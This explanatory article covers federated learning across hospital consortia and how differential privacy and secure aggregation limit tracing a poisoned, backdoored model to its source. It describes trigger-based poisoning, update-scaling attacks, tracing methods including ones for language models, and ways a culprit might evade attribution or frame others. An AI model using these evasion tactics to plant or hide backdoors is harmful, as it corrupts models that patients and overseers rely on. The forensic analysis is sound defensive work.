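# How differential privacy and secure aggregation hinder tracing a poisoned model to its source

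## Data consortia, poisoned models and two privacy techniques

A data consortium is a group of organisations that train one machine-learning model together without showing one another their data. They usually use federated learning, in which each member trains a copy of the model on its own computers and sends back only the result. If the finished model is found to contain a deliberate fault, somebody has to work out which member it came from. Two privacy techniques, differential privacy and secure aggregation, make that harder because each removes some of the evidence that tracing relies on.

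Most of the examples come from medicine. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) gives medical records as the classic case of data that are plentiful but scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. The Cancer AI Alliance, which joins four US cancer centres, is testing eight pilot projects on a shared platform, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. The US National Cancer Institute has built another network and is preparing a member agreement and bylaws, according to its *Federated Learning* page. Such documents are a natural place for a consortium to set out what it will record during training and who may see the record afterwards.

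Suppose that 20 hospitals, each with 5,000 patient records, form a consortium to train a model that looks for tumours in chest X-rays. After 100 rounds of training, the hospitals release the model. Months later, a radiologist notices that the model clears all X-rays with a small white square in one corner, even those with obvious tumours. Whoever investigates the incident has 20 contributors to consider. A consortium of this size is realistic. In *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025) tested federated learning on 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals.

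### A training round

The model is a long list of numbers called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on given records. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a little against the gradient therefore makes the answers slightly better, and training repeats this step many times.

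At the start of a round the aggregator, the server that coordinates training, sends the current parameters w to all 20 hospitals. Hospital i trains on its own records, arrives at somewhat different parameters wᵢ, and sends back the difference:

gᵢ = wᵢ − w

This difference is the hospital's update. The aggregator combines the 20 updates and applies the result to the model:

new w = w + α · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀) / 20

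Here α is a step size. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general form of this scheme, in which other ways of combining updates can replace the average. Federated averaging, a common variant, gives more weight to members with larger datasets (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*), but these hospitals have 5,000 records each and count equally. After 100 rounds the aggregator has received 2,000 updates and no patient records.

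### Poisoned data and manipulated updates

Poisoning means supplying training data or updates to make the model misbehave. Some poisoning ruins a model's accuracy, which ordinary performance tests usually reveal. A backdoor is harder to notice because the bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, in this case the white square. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the technique to a 2017 attack called BadNets, which added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels.

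A culprit at one of the 20 hospitals could take 250 X-rays that show tumours, paste a white square on each, and relabel them as healthy. The hospital's computers would then train as agreed and send a correctly computed update. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and estimates that an attack needs 100 to 500 poisoned samples. It argues that the absolute number matters, not the share of the dataset. The success rates behind this estimate come from laboratory experiments. If the figures hold for this consortium, 250 X-rays would be enough, which is 5% of one hospital's data and 0.25% of the consortium's.

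The culprit could also tamper with the update itself. In the scaling attack that Jia and colleagues describe, a malicious member trains on copies of its records with the trigger added, then multiplies its update by a factor before sending it. Averaging over 20 hospitals divides every update by 20, so multiplying the malicious update by 20 restores it to full strength.

Checking how members computed their updates can help an investigator catch tampering, but it won't expose a member that poisoned its data and then followed the procedure. Jia and colleagues raise this problem with FLDetector, a defence that looks for members whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. The same problem affects secure multi-party computation, in which several servers train on data split so that no server alone can read them. Some versions can stop participants from departing from the protocol, but Rose,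 Lycklama and colleagues (2024) observe in *UTrace* that the input data can still be poisoned.

It is hard to say how likely any of this is in a real consortium. The real poisoning cases that NIST lists concern a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from outside input after release. Abtahi and colleagues work through a hypothetical scenario in which one of 20 to 50 institutions poisons a shared pathology model. Based on expert judgement, they estimate that discovery would take more than a year, and they consider the source very hard to identify.

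### Differential privacy

Keeping records inside the hospital does not by itself keep them private. *SoK*, a survey of secure aggregation by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues, points out that somebody who sees a member's updates may be able to infer one of its training records. The finished model can also leak information through a membership inference attack, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of a rare disease, membership alone reveals the person's diagnosis.

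Differential privacy limits such leaks by making training random in a controlled way. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one protected unit, for example one patient's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Changing one protected unit can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a small allowance δ. Suppose that training without a certain patient's record would produce a model from some group with probability 10%. If ε = 1, including the record can raise that probability to at most about 27%, plus δ. If ε = 0.1, the limit is about 11%, plus δ. Anyone who sees only the resulting model therefore has limited evidence about whether the record was included.

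Small values of ε reduce accuracy, and larger values are often used in practice. NIST cites the 2020 US census, which used ε = 19.61. That value allows one person's data to change the probability of a given output by a factor of more than 300 million, though NIST adds that the theoretical analysis is often worst-case and not tight, so the real protection may be better.

Record-level privacy protects one patient's record, while contributor-level privacy protects everything one hospital supplies. A record-level guarantee also covers groups of records, but it weakens quickly as the group grows. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records. If a hospital supplies 5,000 records and ε = 1, the guarantee allows its data to change the probability of any given model by a factor of up to e^5000, which is effectively no limit. A consortium can therefore protect each patient well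 and still guarantee almost nothing about how much one hospital can change the model.

No computation on a differentially private output can weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it uses no further information about the data. This includes an investigator's analysis of the released model.

The standard way to train with differential privacy has two steps, clipping and noise. Clipping shrinks a gradient or update g so that its length ‖g‖ does not exceed a fixed bound C:

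clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖)

With C = 1, an update of length 4 shrinks to length 1 but keeps its direction, and an update of length 0.5 passes unchanged. The training program then adds up the clipped vectors and adds random noise to every entry of the sum, typically from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where σ sets the strength of the privacy. Noise of a fixed size can mask a contribution only if the contribution has a maximum size, which clipping ensures. Each round uses up some privacy, so the ε for all of training reflects all 100 rounds.

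For record-level privacy, the program clips the gradient of each record separately. DP-SGD, which NIST calls the most widely used algorithm for differentially private training, works this way. For contributor-level privacy, the program clips each hospital's whole update. Clipping whole updates also limits the scaling attack. With α = 1, no hospital can shift the model by more than C/20 in a round, whatever scaling factor it applies. But a malicious hospital still chooses the direction of its update and can shift the model in each of the 100 rounds. According to NIST, clipping and differential privacy can reduce the poisoning of updates to some extent but do not fully prevent it, and they usually reduce accuracy.

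### Secure aggregation

The averaging formula above uses only the sum of the 20 updates, so the hospitals can use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the aggregator the sum but no individual update. For instance, the hospitals can add random masks that cancel out when the aggregator sums the masked updates.

Mansouri and colleagues state the standard requirement for an aggregator that follows the protocol but may try to infer extra information from the messages it handles. It must learn nothing beyond what follows from the sum. If some members secretly share their own information with it, it may learn only the combined total of the remaining honest members. If three of the 20 hospitals colluded with the aggregator, it could learn the total for the other 17. If 19 colluded, it could learn the last hospital's update, because the remaining total would consist of that update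 alone.

The cryptographic versions of secure aggregation have little effect on accuracy, which helps to explain their popularity. They do not limit what the sum, or the model built from it, reveals about patients. Differential privacy does, and a consortium can use both. Under secure aggregation, the aggregator still has everything it needs for training, but it has only 100 sums, instead of 2,000 separate updates, with which to trace a poisoned model.

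### What the investigator wants to know

"Who did it?" can mean several things, and the techniques for answering differ.

The investigator may want to know whose contribution caused the behaviour. The usual tool for this is a responsibility score, which estimates how far one hospital's data or updates pushed the model towards the incident. The investigator may instead want to know who broke a protocol rule, such as a maximum length for updates. A single violation is enough to answer that, and the incident hardly matters. If the hospitals took part under pseudonyms, to hide their participation from rivals or from the aggregator, someone may also need to find out which organisation is "member 7".

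Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The hospital with 250 doctored X-rays caused the backdoor but broke no rule about updates. A hospital with a software bug may send updates that are far too long and do no harm. Lifting member 7's pseudonym reveals a name, which is useful only if there is already some reason to suspect that member.

None of the three establishes intent. Jia and colleagues say a malicious member may be a genuine participant that an attacker has taken over or a fake one that the attacker has added. Abtahi and colleagues mostly consider insiders, such as a radiology technician with routine access to the images. Even if the backdoor is correctly traced to hospital 7, the hospital's management may have known nothing about it.

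Rose and colleagues stress that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners. In a consortium, a method could wrongly accuse any of the many innocent members. If it wrongly accuses each innocent hospital with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false accusation among 19 innocent hospitals is 62%.

### What the investigator can see

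How well anyone can answer these questions depends on the evidence within reach. There are four possible views of it:

| View | In the example | Who would normally have it |
|---|---|---|
| The released model only | One final set of parameters | Anyone who receives the model |
| The sum for each round | 100 sums, each over 20 hospitals | The aggregator, with secure aggregation |
| The individual updates | 2,000 updates, each with its sender | The aggregator, without secure aggregation |
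| The raw data | 100,000 patient records | Each hospital, for its own 5,000 |

Of the evidence in the table, the raw data is generally the most useful for tracing doctored X-rays, as long as the hospital still has the files it trained on and hands them over unaltered. But tampering with an update may leave no trace in the records, so an investigator who suspects it needs the update that the hospital actually sent. Rose and colleagues also point out that data owners may be unavailable by the time of an incident, or that privacy law may have obliged them to delete their data. The training record, meaning whatever the consortium keeps from training for later tracing, is therefore important. In the method of Jia and colleagues, for example, the server stores the models and the individual updates from selected rounds.

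The four views also show that each privacy guarantee holds against particular observers. If the aggregator receives exact updates and adds the noise itself, differential privacy protects the patients from people who see the released model, but not from the aggregator, which has already seen the exact updates. In the local model of differential privacy, participants add noise to their own data before sending it, so the protection holds even if they distrust the aggregator. The results are less accurate, according to OpenDP's *The Local Model* page. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the aggregator but does not limit what people can learn from the released model.

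Whether anyone can trace a backdoor in a "differentially private" model therefore depends on what the investigator can access. The guarantee limits what an investigator can learn from the released model alone, as it does for any other outsider. But the aggregator's files may contain all 2,000 updates exactly as the hospitals sent them.

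## How a contributor is traced when updates are visible

If the 20 hospitals used neither secure aggregation nor noise, the aggregator received every update exactly as its hospital sent it, and an investigator can check each one against the incident.

### Tracing individual records

Research on tracing began with individual training records, in the simpler case where one company holds all the data. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) start from a single input that the model gets wrong and look for the training records responsible. If the model would be at least as confident in its wrong answer without a group of records, they infer that the group probably played no part in the attack.

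A program estimates how forgetting each record would change the model, then groups records with similar effects into two clusters, because trying every possible group would take far too long. It tests the clusters, discards one that looks harmless, and splits the remaining records again until it can't narrow them further. Retraining the model for each test would be slow, so the program fine-tunes it to forget a cluster by training it to give all answers equal probability on those records.

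Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In each, at least 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. They also tried influence functions, an older technique that estimates each record's effect separately, which scored below 69% on both measures against a simple backdoor. They attribute the low scores to poisoning being a group effect, in which each record contributes very little.

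The method needs all the training data in one place, so a consortium can't use it as it stands. But a hospital's update already combines the effects of the records the hospital trained on in that round, so an investigator who has the updates does not need to search for the group of records.

### The responsibility score

FLForensics, a method by Jia and colleagues, uses this kind of evidence. By default, the server saves its training record every tenth round, and tracing starts only after somebody reports an incident. In the hospital example, the radiologist would submit an X-ray x, which shows a tumour and a white square, along with the model's wrong answer y, "healthy".

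The method measures the incident with the cross-entropy loss. If the model with parameters w gives answer y a probability p, then

ℓ(x, y; w) = −ln p

Because y is the wrong answer here, a low loss means the backdoor works. A model that gives "healthy" a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives it 99% has a loss of 0.01. Training lowered this loss, and the responsibility score estimates how much each hospital contributed to the drop.

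Let wₜ be the model at the start of round t. If the round changes the parameters only slightly, the first-order (Taylor) expansion of the loss gives

ℓ(x, y; wₜ₊₁) ≈ ℓ(x, y; wₜ) + ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Summing over all T rounds makes the intermediate losses cancel:

ℓ(x, y; w₁) − ℓ(x, y; wₜ₌T₊₁) ≈ −Σₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · (wₜ₊₁ − wₜ)

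With n hospitals and plain averaging, the change in round t is αₜ times the average of the updates gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾. Substituting this into the sum splits the fall in loss into one part per hospital:

fall in loss ≈ (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n, where sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

Jia and colleagues derive the same sᵢ by treating each update as if it alone had moved the model. The minus sign makes the score positive for a hospital whose updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. An update that leaves this loss unchanged scores zero, however large it is.

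In practice the sum covers only the saved rounds. Jia and colleagues also rescaled every update to length 1 before scoring it, to reduce the effect of differences in size. After these changes the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss, but an investigator can still use them to compare hospitals.

### Three hospitals and two rounds

A model with only two parameters can illustrate the arithmetic. Raising the first makes the model more likely to call any X-ray healthy, and raising the second makes it more likely to do so when it sees a white square. (Parameters in real models rarely have such simple meanings.) Hospital A is the culprit, hospital B is a screening centre where almost every X-ray is healthy, and hospital C is a cancer centre. All updates have length 1, and α = 1.

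For the incident, the gradient of the loss is (−1, −2) in round 1 and (−1, −1) in round 2.

| Hospital | Update in round 1 | Update in round 2 | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the culprit | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 |
| B, the screening centre | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C, the cancer centre | (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |

A's score for round 1, for instance, is −[(−1 × 0) + (−2 × 1)] = 2. The three scores average 1.4, which is the predicted fall in loss. If the model originally gave the wrong answer a probability of 10%, that fall would raise the probability to about 41%.

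The culprit has the highest score, but B also scores well above zero, even though it did nothing wrong. Its data from healthy patients trained the model to call X-rays healthy in general, including those with a white square.

### Honest contributors with unusual data

Any honest contributor with many records of the attacker's chosen label can end up in B's position. This would be common in medicine, where hospitals specialise. Jia and colleagues measured the problem by running their method with only the first score on 15 combinations of attack and dataset. In 13 of them, the method wrongly flagged between 10% and 16% of the honest contributors.

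Other methods of examining updates also flag honest contributors. *FedSurrogate* (2026) presents a defence that compares contributors' updates with one another during training, and reports that its first clustering step produces substantial false positives when contributors' data differ. *FedAttr* (2026) tries to identify which contributors to a language model trained on documents that carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern. The shared model passes on traces of the watermark from earlier rounds, so a simple test of individual updates wrongly flagged honest contributors more than 57% of the time.

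FLForensics distinguishes specialised hospitals from culprits by computing a second score, s′ᵢ, using the same formula but replacing the incident with an unrelated input x′ that has the same label y. This input can be an image of random pixels, so the server needs no patient data. A screening centre should push both inputs towards "healthy", while a culprit should mainly push the one with the trigger.

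In the example, x′ has no white square, so the gradient of its loss is (−1, 0) in both rounds. The second scores are 0.6 for A, 2 for B and −1.8 for C. B's updates favoured "healthy" equally for both inputs, while A's favoured it far more for the incident than for x′.

### From scores to an accusation

The final step turns the pairs of scores into a list of accused contributors:

1. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, groups contributors with similar pairs. It does not need to know the number of groups in advance. The method first rescales each score by its range, so that neither dominates.
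2. The method sets aside every group whose average first score is zero or negative.
3. For each remaining group, it divides the total of the second scores by the total of the first. A low ratio means that the group pushed the incident much harder than the unrelated input.
4. It computes the same ratio for all the remaining groups together and uses the result as a cutoff. It accuses every group at or below the cutoff, and judges contributors that fit no group individually.

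Three hospitals are too few to cluster, so each forms its own group. The method excludes C because its first score is negative. A's ratio is 0.6/3.4 = 0.18, and B's is 2/2 = 1. Only A's ratio is below the cutoff of 2.6/5.4 = 0.48, so the method flags A and not B.

The cutoff is a weighted average of the groups' own ratios, so at least one group's ratio is always at or below it. Once any group has a positive average first score, the method will identify at least one group as responsible, even if the incident was an ordinary model error.

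Jia and colleagues assume that the incident is an attack, but they also suggest a way to check. If every remaining group's ratio is between 0.2 and 5, the investigator should treat the incident as an ordinary error. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors, so an investigator in a consortium would be unwise to skip it.

Jia and colleagues also prove that the scores separate malicious contributors from honest ones, but they assume most of what they set out to prove. They assume that in every saved round, each malicious update lowers the loss on the incident at least as much as any honest update does, and each honest update lowers the loss on the unrelated input at least as much as any malicious update does. They also assume that the loss is linear near each saved model. They acknowledge that these assumptions may fail in practice, so the experiments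 are better evidence.

### How well it works

The experiments used four image datasets and one of tweets, none of them medical. They had 100 contributors, or 40 with a dataset of fruit photographs, and 20% of the contributors were malicious. Training ran for 1,000 to 2,000 rounds, and the server saved 100 to 200 of them.

Jia and colleagues tried three attacks on each dataset. The scaling attack used a default factor of 1, which leaves the update at its normal size and makes the attacker harder to spot. The "a little is enough" attack computes the malicious update by solving an optimisation problem. The edge attack mislabels unusual inputs instead of using a trigger, for example by labelling photographs of unripe bananas as cucumbers.

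In 11 of the 15 combinations, FLForensics flagged every malicious contributor and no honest ones. In the other four, it flagged at least 87.5% of malicious contributors and at most three of 80 honest ones (3.8%). Jia and colleagues also adapted Poison Forensics to the same task and gave it access to all the contributors' data, but it wrongly flagged up to 37.5% of honest contributors.

They then varied the conditions, using the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. These were some of the harder cases:

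| Condition | Success rate of the backdoor | Detection rate | False accusation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| Culprits attack only every tenth round | 12% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Culprits attack in each round with 20% probability | 20% | 65% | 1.3% |
| Trigger in a random place in each image | 10% | 70% | 0% |
| Trigger of only 2 × 2 pixels | 0.1% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 40% of contributors malicious | Not given | 95% | 0% |
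| Contributors' data very uneven | Not given | 85% | 0% |
| Only 10 saved rounds | Not given | 100% | 3.8% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that whatever hides attackers from the method also weakens their attack. The table mostly supports this, but a weak backdoor can still do a lot of harm. Culprits who attacked at random in a fifth of the rounds produced a backdoor that worked one time in five, and about a third of them escaped detection. A tumour detector that missed a fifth of the tumours marked with a white square, for example, would be dangerous.

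In the row for the tiny trigger, there was no working backdoor to trace. The method's cutoff missed every culprit and wrongly flagged one in eight honest contributors.

FLForensics also does not work on poisoning that lowers accuracy on inputs in general. The reported misclassified input is then the same kind of input as the unrelated one, so comparing their scores does not help trace the poisoning.

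The results are harder to apply to 20 hospitals with one culprit. Every experiment had at least eight malicious contributors, and the clustering settings required at least seven members per group, so a lone culprit could never form a group. If the honest hospitals' groups all had negative average first scores, there would be no cutoff. Jia and colleagues did not test malicious shares below 10% because they consider such attacks ineffective, but Abtahi and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, which suggests otherwise. An investigator could still compute both scores and look for a hospital that stands out, but the published error rates would not apply.

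### Language models

Contributors' individual results also make it possible to trace text from a language model. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that the shared model's parameters are a weighted average of the contributors' parameters. A neuron's output before its activation function is therefore the same weighted average of the outputs that the contributors' versions of the neuron would give for the same input.

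For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model generates, ProToken runs each contributor's version of selected late layers. It weights the outputs by how strongly they affect the choice of that token, then adds up each contributor's results over the whole response. The contributor with the highest total is the likely source.

Gill and colleagues tested ProToken by planting backdoors in known contributors, so they could check its answers. Its accuracy averaged 98.62% across 16 combinations of model and subject area, and stayed above 92% with 55 contributors. ProToken needs each contributor's own model from the round in question, the same kind of evidence that FLForensics uses.

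### Contributors who play to the score

A contributor that knows how the scoring works may try to influence it. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* for contribution scores, which credit each participant for improving the model and could be used to divide payments. One of ten participants added a small amount of synthetic data to its training, using labels that its own data lacked. It tuned the synthetic data so that its update pointed in the direction the shared model was already moving.

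In one test, this participant rose from last place to second, while the model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The honest participants' shares of the credit also shifted. A standard filter for unusual updates almost never caught the manipulation.

Gao and colleagues have not shown that a culprit can escape FLForensics, because contribution scores measure general usefulness and responsibility scores concern one incident. But their result gives reason to worry that a culprit could add many ordinary healthy X-rays to its training data, which might raise its second score and make it resemble a screening centre. Jia and colleagues tested evasions that changed the trigger or the timing of the attack, but none that aimed at the second score. They also leave open what happens if somebody crafts the input that starts the investigation, perhaps to frame another member.

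### What tracing needs

Besides the incident itself, an investigator can draw on four kinds of evidence. FLForensics needs all of them except the size of the updates, and privacy measures can take away or degrade each one:

- **Separate updates linked to identities.** The score of a sum is only the sum of the scores, so it cannot show which of 20 hospitals was responsible. Secure aggregation leaves the aggregator with just such a sum, although Rose and colleagues have a way to compute scores on data that stay hidden.
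- **The direction of each update.** This determines whether a hospital pushed the model towards the incident or away from it. The noise in differential privacy blurs it.
- **The size of each update.** Jia and colleagues removed size from their scores, but an investigator needs it to estimate how far a hospital actually moved the model, or to spot a scaling attack. Clipping hides how long an update was if it exceeded the bound.
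- **A training record.** The investigator needs the saved models to compute the gradients and the saved updates to compare with them. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which traces poisoned code suggestions, notes that tracing in federated learning typically assumes such a record. For a small image model, 150 saved rounds with 100 contributors took up 15 GB. With a billion parameters at four bytes each, the hospitals' 2,000 updates would take up 8 TB. The record is also a privacy risk, because anybody who breaks into the server after training can read the updates, and a consortium may decide to delete it for that reason.

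## What differential privacy hides in the released model

Suppose the 20 hospitals trained with differential privacy, and the aggregator deleted its files when training ended. The investigator has the released model, the X-ray that prompted the inquiry and unlimited computing power. How much the investigator can learn from these about one hospital follows almost directly from the definition of differential privacy.

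### An accusation as a statistical test

In this example, hospital 7 is the suspect. It supplied either honest data or the same data with 250 X-rays doctored. For now, we assume the other 19 hospitals' data are the same in both cases.

Training is random, so the same data could have produced many different models. The investigator's method would lead to an accusation for some of these models and not for others. Let S be the set of models that lead to an accusation. Then

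false accusation rate = Pr[M(honest data) ∈ S]

detection rate = Pr[M(poisoned data) ∈ S]

Contributor-level privacy covers any two datasets that differ only in what one hospital supplies, and any set of outputs. It therefore covers these two datasets and this S, which gives

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false accusation rate + δ

Wasserman and Zhou proved this for δ = 0 in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008). Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath showed in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) that limits of this kind on the two error rates are equivalent to differential privacy.

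Suppose the consortium will tolerate a false accusation rate of 1%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the detection rate is at most 2.7%. Accusing hospital 7 at random 1% of the time would give a detection rate of 1%, so examining the model helps an investigator very little. The limit rises to 7.4% with ε = 2 and 55% with ε = 4.

With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which rules out nothing. Applying the definition to the models that do not lead to an accusation gives a companion inequality:

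1 − false accusation rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − detection rate) + δ

This one keeps the limit below 100%, but at ε = 8 it still allows a detection rate of 99.97%.

These figures assume that ε refers to replacing one hospital's contribution with another. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) describes this convention and a common alternative, in which ε refers to adding or removing a contribution. Under the alternative, replacing honest data with poisoned data takes a removal and an addition, so a stated ε of 1 allows a combined ε of 2, and the limit rises from 2.7% to 7.4%. A consortium agreement that gives a value for ε should also state the convention.

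The limit applies even to an investigator who knows the other 19 hospitals' data exactly and has both possible versions of hospital 7's data. It also applies to an investigator who knows less, because Wasserman and Zhou's proof averages over the unknown data and the inequality still holds.

### Why a better analysis cannot beat the limit

The derivation assumes nothing about how the investigator decides whom to accuse. An investigator could test the model on a million X-rays with white squares, or train a second network to recognise poisoned models. Either method sorts the possible models into those that lead to an accusation and those that do not, and the inequality holds for every such sorting. If the method is randomised, the inequality holds for each possible draw of its random numbers and therefore on average.

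*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) proves the same for any processing of a private output, so the limit also applies to future techniques.

If, however, the hospitals trained again on the same data with fresh noise and released another model with ε = 1, the two guarantees would add up to ε = 2. The investigator could then detect up to 7.4% of culprits at the same false accusation rate. But this would require the hospitals' cooperation and weaken the protection of everyone whose data went into both models.

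*Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reviews methods that score training records by their estimated effect on a model. People use these scores for auditing and for assigning responsibility, but the methods look for the effect of a single record, which is exactly what differential privacy limits. Fu and colleagues find that simply adding enough noise to make the scores private often destroys the ranking that made them useful.

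### The tighter limit for Gaussian noise

A pair of values for ε and δ does not fully describe a training procedure. If the noise is Gaussian, as it usually is, the exact limit is often much lower than the one the pair implies.

Let μ be the largest shift that one hospital's contribution can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Dong and colleagues show that deciding whether the hospital poisoned its data is at least as hard as the following task. Somebody draws a single number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the investigator has to say whether its mean was 0 or μ. The best method is to accuse whenever the number exceeds a threshold. For a false accusation rate of a, this gives

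detection rate ≤ 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) − μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At a = 1% the threshold is 2.33. If μ = 1, a guilty hospital's number exceeds it with a probability of 9.2%.

Dong and colleagues also give an exact formula for converting μ into pairs of ε and δ. The table uses it to compare the two limits at a false accusation rate of 1%, with δ = 0.00001:

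| ε | μ | Limit on detection from ε and δ alone | Limit on detection for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 4.38 | 1 | 80% | 9.2% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 25% |

So ε = 8 does not usefully limit the detection rate by itself, but Gaussian noise that achieves ε = 8 at this δ does. An investigator who knew only the stated ε might spend months analysing a model without ever being able to achieve a detection rate above 25%. Recording the type and amount of noise as well as ε would help the consortium avoid this.

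Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, an investigator could keep the rates of false accusations and missed culprits at about 7% each.

### One culprit among 20 hospitals

An investigation usually starts with more than one suspect. Suppose exactly one of the 20 hospitals poisoned the model and the investigator has no evidence yet about which one, so each has a 5% probability of guilt. The investigator then studies the model and updates these probabilities using Bayes' rule.

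The scenario in which hospital 7 is guilty differs from the one in which hospital 12 is guilty in two contributions, because each hospital's data are poisoned in one scenario and clean in the other. The guarantee therefore applies twice. With δ = 0, any given model is at most e^(2ε) times as likely under one scenario as under the other.

Let pᵢ be the probability of the observed model if hospital i is guilty. Because the suspects start out equal, Bayes' rule gives

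Pr[7 is guilty | model] = p₇ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀)

The result is largest when each of the other 19 probabilities is as small as the guarantee allows, namely p₇ / e^(2ε). This gives

Pr[7 is guilty | model] ≤ e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

For ε = 1 the limit is 7.39 / 26.39, or about 28%, so even the most incriminating model possible would leave a 72% probability that somebody else did it. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 6%, barely above the starting probability, and for ε = 3 it is 95%. If ε is defined for adding or removing a contribution, the two replacements count as four steps, and the limit for ε = 1 rises to 74%.

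A typical model would be less revealing. If all 20 hospitals were honest, an investigator's method would name hospital i with some probability qᵢ. Making hospital i guilty changes only one contribution, so the method then names it with probability at most e^ε × qᵢ. The 20 values of qᵢ add up to at most 1, so the method's success rate, averaged over the 20 possible culprits, is at most e^ε / 20. With ε = 1 that is 13.6%, compared with 5% for a blind guess.

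Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove a limit of the same form for attackers who try to work out a hidden record. Their limit depends on the attacker's success rate without the model and on the whole trade-off between the two kinds of error. For the 20 suspects with Gaussian noise, the same reasoning gives a success rate of at most 8% for μ = 0.27, 26% for μ = 1 and 51% for μ = 1.67.

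The 28% limit holds only when δ = 0. With a positive δ, some rare models could be far more incriminating. Gaussian noise puts no fixed limit on how much a single model can reveal, although models that reveal a lot are very unlikely.

These limits also work against innocent hospitals. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability that hospital 7 is guilty can't fall below about 0.7%, so analysing the model can never clear it completely.

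### Protecting a hospital or protecting a record

All of these limits assume contributor-level privacy, which greatly reduces model accuracy in a consortium of 20. If the training program clips whole updates to length C and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, replacing one hospital's update can shift the sum by up to 2C, so μ = 2/σ for one round. The squares of μ add across rounds with independent noise, so μ = 20/σ after 100 rounds.

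To reach μ = 1, which Dong and colleagues consider borderline, the program needs σ = 20. The noise in each entry then has a standard deviation of 20C, while the sum of all 20 clipped updates has length at most 20C. A model trained this way would learn almost nothing about tumours. The same noise would matter much less if a million phones contributed instead of 20 hospitals.

Record-level privacy is easier to afford because one record among 100,000 needs far less noise to hide it. It limits accusations much less. Start with hospital 7's honest data, D₀, and doctor one X-ray at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D₂₅₀. Each dataset differs from the one before it in a single record, so the guarantee applies at every step:

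Pr[M(D₂₅₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₂₄₉) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(250ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

This is why ε grows to kε for a group of k records when δ = 0, a property known as group privacy. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the limits are:

| ε for one record | Poisoned records | ε for the group | Limit on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 250 | 250 | None in practice |
| 0.01 | 250 | 2.5 | 12% |
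| 0.01 | 750 | 7.5 | 99.9% |

With ε = 1 per record, the guarantee no longer usefully limits detection once the culprit has doctored five X-rays. With ε = 0.01, it still limits detection to 12% when the culprit has doctored 250. The scenario where hospital 7 is the culprit would then differ from the one where hospital 12 is by 500 records, so the investigator's suspicion of either hospital could rise from 5% to at most 89%.

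A positive δ grows too. For k records it becomes

δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and k = 250, this multiplies δ by about 1,100, so a δ of 0.00001 adds 1.1 percentage points to the limit on detection. For Gaussian noise, Dong and colleagues show that μ grows in proportion to group size, so μ = 0.01 per record becomes 2.5 for 250 records and allows a detection rate of up to 57%.

The relevant k is the number of records the culprit changed, which may be far smaller than the number the hospital supplied. A culprit who needs fewer poisoned records gets more protection from record-level privacy. But if the culprit makes up an update instead of computing it from records, k no longer describes what changed, and the record-level guarantee may not limit detection at all.

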